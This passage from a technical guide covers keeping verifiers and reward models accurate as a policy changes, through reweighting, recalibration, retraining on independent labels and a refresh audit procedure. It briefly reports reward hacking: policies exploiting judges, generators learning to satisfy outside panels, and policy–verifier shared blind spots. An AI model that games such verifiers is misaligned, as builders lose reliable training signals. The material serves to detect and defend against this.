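| Adjust the intercept | The new success rate | The same change in the odds of success on every prompt | Changes that differ between prompts, and new kinds of mistakes |
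| Recalibrate on fresh attempts | A few hundred labels, more for separate fits by difficulty | Probabilities that are wrong by different amounts on easy and hard prompts | The order of attempts at the same prompt |
| Reweight the old data and retrain | The probability of every old attempt under both policies | A changed mix of the kinds of attempts that the old policy also produced | Kinds of attempts that are rare or absent in the old data |
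| Add attempts by other policies and retrain | Labels for the added attempts | Reliance on one policy's style | Mistakes that only the new policy makes |
| Collect attempts by the new policy and retrain | Thousands of new labels | All of these changes, if the new mistakes can be recognized at all | Whatever the policy changes next |

The policy update described earlier raised the pass rate on hard prompts to 0.5 and made mistakes more convincing. An attempt at a hard prompt is now correct with probability 0.60 if it passes the check and 0.20 if it fails. Recalibrating on hard prompts with an intercept of 1.05 and a slope of 0.59 produces both values, which no constant could do. But recalibration leaves the AUC among attempts at the same prompt at 0.65, so it doesn't improve best of N. Only retraining can teach the verifier other signs that distinguish the new mistakes from correct attempts.

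### Reweighting attempts by the old policy

Retraining does not always require new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labelled data and give more weight to answers that the new policy is more likely to write. They train their reward models on preferences between two answers, but the derivation also applies to correctness labels.

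Let g(a | x) be the probability that a policy writes answer a to prompt x. The probability of drawing a prompt and two answers, and of a judge preferring the first answer, is

$$P(x)\;g(a\mid x)\;g(b\mid x)\;P(a\text{ preferred to }b\mid x).$$

Only the two middle factors depend on the policy. Dividing this expression for the new policy by the same expression for the old one cancels the rest and leaves the weight

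$$w = \frac{g_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)\;g_{\text{new}}(b\mid x)}{g_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\;g_{\text{old}}(b\mid x)}.$$

Multiplying each old pair's loss by w makes the expected average equal to the expected loss on pairs from the new policy. For a verifier trained on single attempts with correctness labels, the same cancellation reduces the weight to one ratio, g_new(a | x)/g_old(a | x).

These weights help a verifier that relies on rough signs of correctness. A verifier that could always tell from the text whether an attempt is correct would not need them, because the same text is equally correct whichever policy wrote it. On hard prompts in the running example, the average weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for correct attempts, 0.30/0.27 = 1.1 for incorrect attempts that pass the check, and 0.20/0.63 = 0.32 for incorrect attempts that fail it. An ideal verifier retrained with these weights gives the right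 probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20. Reweighting can therefore account for more convincing mistakes, provided the old policy already made some of them. However, the effective sample size is at most 35% of the number of attempts, and it is lower if the weights vary within these three groups.

Strictly, every policy update requires a new set of weights and a newly trained reward model. Ackermann and colleagues approximate this in stages:

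1. Train a reward model on labelled pairs from the starting policy.
2. Train the policy with it on 100,000 sampled answers.
3. Compute the weights for the original pairs under the current policy, and retrain the reward model on those pairs.
4. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, and repeat from step 3.

Policy training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalize moving away from the previous stage's policy, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near that policy.

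In the main experiments, a larger reward model labeled about 278,000 training pairs and evaluated the results in place of human judges. With three stages, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training, averaged over three runs. A Qwen model improved from 80.5% to 89.6% in a single run. On a chatbot task, the gains were about three percentage points. Retraining the reward model increased total training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

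It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the weights. In a single run on summaries, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training and 71.7% with the full method. Changing only the reference point of the penalty and keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%.

The weights were also nearly equal. Ackermann and colleagues capped each ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001 to reduce variance. The largest possible weight was therefore 1.002, and even a pair that had become a billion times less likely had a weight of 0.98. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. They did not include a comparison with a reward model retrained at each stage with all weights equal to 1. The derivation is sound, but these language-model experiments barely test it. They did use the full weights in a two-dimensional toy problem with a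 tiny reward model, where the method nearly reached the best policy while ordinary training stalled.

### Why long answers produce extreme weights

The derivation requires the old policy to give a positive probability to everything the new policy might write. Language models meet this condition because they give every possible next token some probability, but meeting it doesn't limit the size of the importance weights.

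The logarithm of the ratio for a whole attempt is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so its variance grows with the attempt's length. If the token log-ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their sum is approximately normal, the effective sample size for attempts of T tokens is a fraction e^(−0.01T) of the number of attempts. That fraction is 37% at 100 tokens, 5% at 300 and 0.005% at 1,000, where 100,000 stored attempts have an effective sample size of about five. The answers in the chatbot experiment had at most 106 tokens, while a reasoning model's attempt can run to many thousands.

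Theoretical results support the same warning. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) likewise multiplies the reward model's error on its training data by a coefficient that measures how far the policy has moved from that data.

A few fresh attempts help considerably. If 10% of the training attempts come from the new policy and 90% from the old one, the correct weight is

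$$\frac{g_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{0.9\,g_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)+0.1\,g_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)},$$

which can never exceed 10. Ackermann and colleagues used a ratio of this form to limit their weights, but without any fresh answers in the data, so it introduced some bias. With the fresh attempts included, the formula is exact. In the worst case, the old attempts add almost nothing and the effective sample size is about the number of fresh ones.

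### Reweighting does not undo an earlier filter

The ratio of policy probabilities measures only how the policy changed, so it doesn't account for how the builder selected the data. For example, the policy may be unchanged while the builder kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect attempts at a hard prompt. Every ratio is then 1, and the verifier still learns that an attempt that passes the check has a 0.75 probability of being correct, instead of 0.25.

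The full weight also divides by the selection probability π:

$$w = \frac{g_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{g_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\;\pi(x,a,y)},$$

where y is the correctness label. Prompts that the old filter always dropped still have no attempts to weight, and these are often the ones that an improved policy has just begun to solve.

### Adding attempts by other policies

A verifier trained on attempts from several policies may depend less on patterns specific to any one of them. Shum and colleagues tested this for coding agents with three kinds of training data: attempts by the policy under evaluation, attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and a mixture.

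| Source of training attempts | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.785 | 0.727 | 0.148 | 0.067 | 58.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.728 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| Both | 0.804 | 0.751 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 59.6% | 70.2% |

The mixture had the best AUC for both policies, by about 0.02. On Max, however, the policy's own attempts gave better calibration, and the mixture had the lowest best-of-32 result, though the highest and lowest results differed by only four of 500 tasks. By most measures, the policy's own data was hardly better than data from Claude. The experiment supports using more than one source, but it compares different models at one point in time, so it doesn't measure how quickly attempts by an earlier version of the same policy go out of date.

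In the *Aletheia* study (January 2026), "on-policy" data means verdicts that the verifier samples during its own training, not fresh attempts by the policy it judges. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. Training on fresh verdicts instead of a fixed set of stored ones raised average accuracy by 23.3 percentage points for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, but only by 6.7 points for one with 14 billion. Much of the gap for the small verifier arose because it gave a readable answer only 43% of the time after training on stored verdicts. A builder with a large verifier can therefore save money by reusing stored verdicts, but this result is not evidence about reusing old attempts.

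Their separate test sets are more informative about a changing policy. These are the results for verifiers trained on fresh verdicts with the largest reasoning budget:

| Verifier size | Programs like the training data | Programs by stronger models | More convincing wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% |

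The middle column differs from the training data only in which models wrote the programs, and the last column differs only in how many tests the wrong programs pass. Wrong programs that passed more tests hurt the verifier far more than programs from stronger models. The test sets use different problems, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that a builder should check how the policy's mistakes have changed before creating a new training set just because there is a new model.

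### Refreshing a verifier on its own labels

The old verifier is the easiest source of labels for fresh attempts, but its labels contain no new information about correctness. On hard prompts in the running example, it assigns attempts that pass the check a 0.25 probability of being correct, although 60% of them now are. If the builder samples labels from the old verifier's probabilities, a retrained verifier learns 0.25 again. Labeling every attempt scored below 0.5 as incorrect is worse, because the new verifier then learns a probability of zero for these attempts.

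Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured the effect of repeated refreshes on networks that both generate images and judge whether an image matches its prompt. They compared each network's scores with those of an outside panel of three separately trained models of human preferences. With the network's judging weights frozen, the rank correlation between its scores and the panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy changed during training.

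Chen and Pan then trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they updated the judge on the current policy's images, using the judge's own labels, and froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each refresh and then declined, peaking at 0.50 after the first refresh and 0.19 after the fourth.

These experiments concern images, and the panel measures preferences rather than correctness, so a verifier for mathematics or code may decline at a very different rate. Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs in text. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that became less accurate as reinforcement learning continued.

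Even sparse outside judgments reduced the damage. On GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, the generator scored 0.495 before training and 0.449 after training on the judge's frozen scores. When the panel's scores replaced the judge's on one image in 16, the generator scored 0.544. Using the panel for every image gave only 0.515, while the panel's own average score rose far more. The generator had probably learned to satisfy the panel, so outside judges can be exploited too.

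Chen and Pan used these outside scores as rewards but did not retrain the judge on them. A small experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested retraining on independent labels. In each of ten rounds, it sampled 512 programs, ran the 32 that a learned verifier scored highest, and added the results to the verifier's training data. The true reward of the selected programs rose from 0.154 to 0.306. With a frozen verifier, it fell from 0.154 to 0.125.

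This design never labels correct programs with low scores, so the verifier has little chance to learn that it was wrong to reject them. *OPV* (2025), a verifier of long solutions, also uses its latest version to select what people annotate next. Adding a small random sample to each round would give every attempt some chance of being labeled.

Imperfect labels can still contain independent information. Pan and colleagues use a majority vote as a label, which adds information beyond the verifier's judgment of one attempt. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) combines a fixed set of examples with known labels and fresh attempts labelled by the model. The fixed examples keep the meaning of "correct" from drifting, and the fresh ones bring the training data closer to the policy's current outputs. *VeriFine* (2026), a method for training models to reason about physical situations, requests human guidance when the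 judge is the main obstacle to further improvement.

The amount of independent checking needed depends on the verifier's errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained policies with a faulty verifier, substituting an accurate one at regular intervals. When the faulty verifier alone made training level off, using the accurate one every tenth step repaired most of the damage. When it made training collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the accurate verifier every second step.

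### When the verifier selects the policy's training data

Builders often train a policy on attempts that the verifier accepted, which *No Free Checker* calls a generate-filter-train loop. If they then train the next verifier on the policy's later attempts, the old verifier has influenced that data by changing what the policy writes, and possibly also by selecting which attempts remain.

Suppose the check in the running example is the old verifier, and the builder keeps only attempts that pass it. A quarter of the kept attempts are incorrect, and on hard prompts three quarters are. Training the policy on this set teaches it to reproduce those mistakes. If the builder then trains the next verifier on the same set and uses acceptance as the label, the mistakes are labeled correct. Accurate labels remove that error, but the set still contains no attempts that the old verifier rejected.

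In their 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that policies and the models that judge them often develop shared blind spots when they adapt to each other. This problem may not show up in results on the training prompts. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026), Lin used a fixed verifier to choose the best and worst of four attempts at each question, then trained the policy on these pairs. On MMMU, a set of questions with images, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 points on 200 held-out ones.

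The verifier's errors explain only part of this gap, because training on correctly ordered pairs also raised scores more on the training questions (6.7 points) than on the held-out ones (0.8 points). The held-out decline is also small for a test of this size. But a builder who looked only at the training questions would have concluded that the verifier was working.

Lin raised the held-out gain to 1.0 point by keeping only pairs in which the verifier gave the preferred attempt a high score. This filter may be good for training a policy, but it makes the data even less suitable for training a verifier. The builder should therefore sample the verifier's data separately, before applying any filter meant for the policy's data.

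Fresh attempts also become less useful for testing a verifier as the policy improves, because they contain fewer failures. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) examines this problem in verifiers that each judge one component of a task. Once the policy has mastered a component, agreement between that component's verifier and the outcome of the whole task can fall even though the verifier has not become worse. A builder who reacts to the fall may then replace a good verifier. The paper recommends testing the component directly, preferably on a reference set that preserves failures.

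As a model succeeds more often, estimates of the verifier's false acceptance rate become less precise because there are fewer failures to measure it on. If 200 of 400 independent attempts fail, a false acceptance rate of 30% has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. At a success rate of 95%, only 20 attempts fail and the standard error is 10 points.

### A refresh procedure

These results suggest the following routine. It is a synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

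1. **Decide when to audit.** Run an audit for every new policy version, and at fixed intervals while the verifier supplies rewards. Run an extra one if the mean score, the share of accepted attempts or the length of attempts changes sharply. Such a change is a reason to collect labels, not yet a reason to retrain, because without labels the builder can't tell a higher pass rate from more convincing mistakes.

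2. **Label the same kind of unfiltered sample each round.** The builder can reserve 200 randomly chosen prompts, keep them out of all training, and label two fresh attempts at each. Using the same prompts makes changes easier to detect. If the policy has not changed, the standard error of the difference between two rounds is 2.5 points, compared with 4.3 points with new prompts each time. The builder should replace the set if users begin to send different prompts.

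3. **Test the verifier on old failures.** A stored set of labelled attempts, including mistakes by earlier versions, shows whether a new verifier has lost the ability to recognize them. It complements the fresh sample and can't replace it, because it contains none of the new policy's mistakes.

4. **Choose the cheapest repair that fits the errors.** The pattern of errors across difficulty shows whether a new intercept is enough or separate fits are needed. A lower AUC among attempts at the same prompt calls for retraining if the system uses best of N or relative rewards. Two attempts at each of 200 prompts measure this AUC only to within about 8 points, so detecting a smaller decline requires more attempts.

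5. **Re-estimate the pass rates before building new training data.** The old counts describe the old policy, so the builder should repeat the two-batch sampling with the new version, again keeping some prompts that look too easy or too hard.

6. **Combine old and new data by version.** Using the same ratio of correct to incorrect attempts within each version keeps a version's style from predicting correctness. Prior correction can then restore the new policy's success rate if the ratio is the only thing selection changed.

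7. **Audit the repaired verifier before using it**, on prompts that played no part in the repair.

The record for each training example needs three items besides those listed earlier: the attempt's log-probability under the policy version that generated it, at the sampling settings used; the version of the verifier that helped select the attempt, if any; and the source of the label, whether a program, a person or another model. The log-probability is easy to save during sampling but impossible to recover once that policy version is gone.

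The builder needs to keep old counts when adding new ones. If an earlier version of the model solved a prompt in two of 16 attempts and the current version solves it in nine of 16, the builder needs the old count to work out how the stored attempts were selected and the new count to correct scores for the current version.
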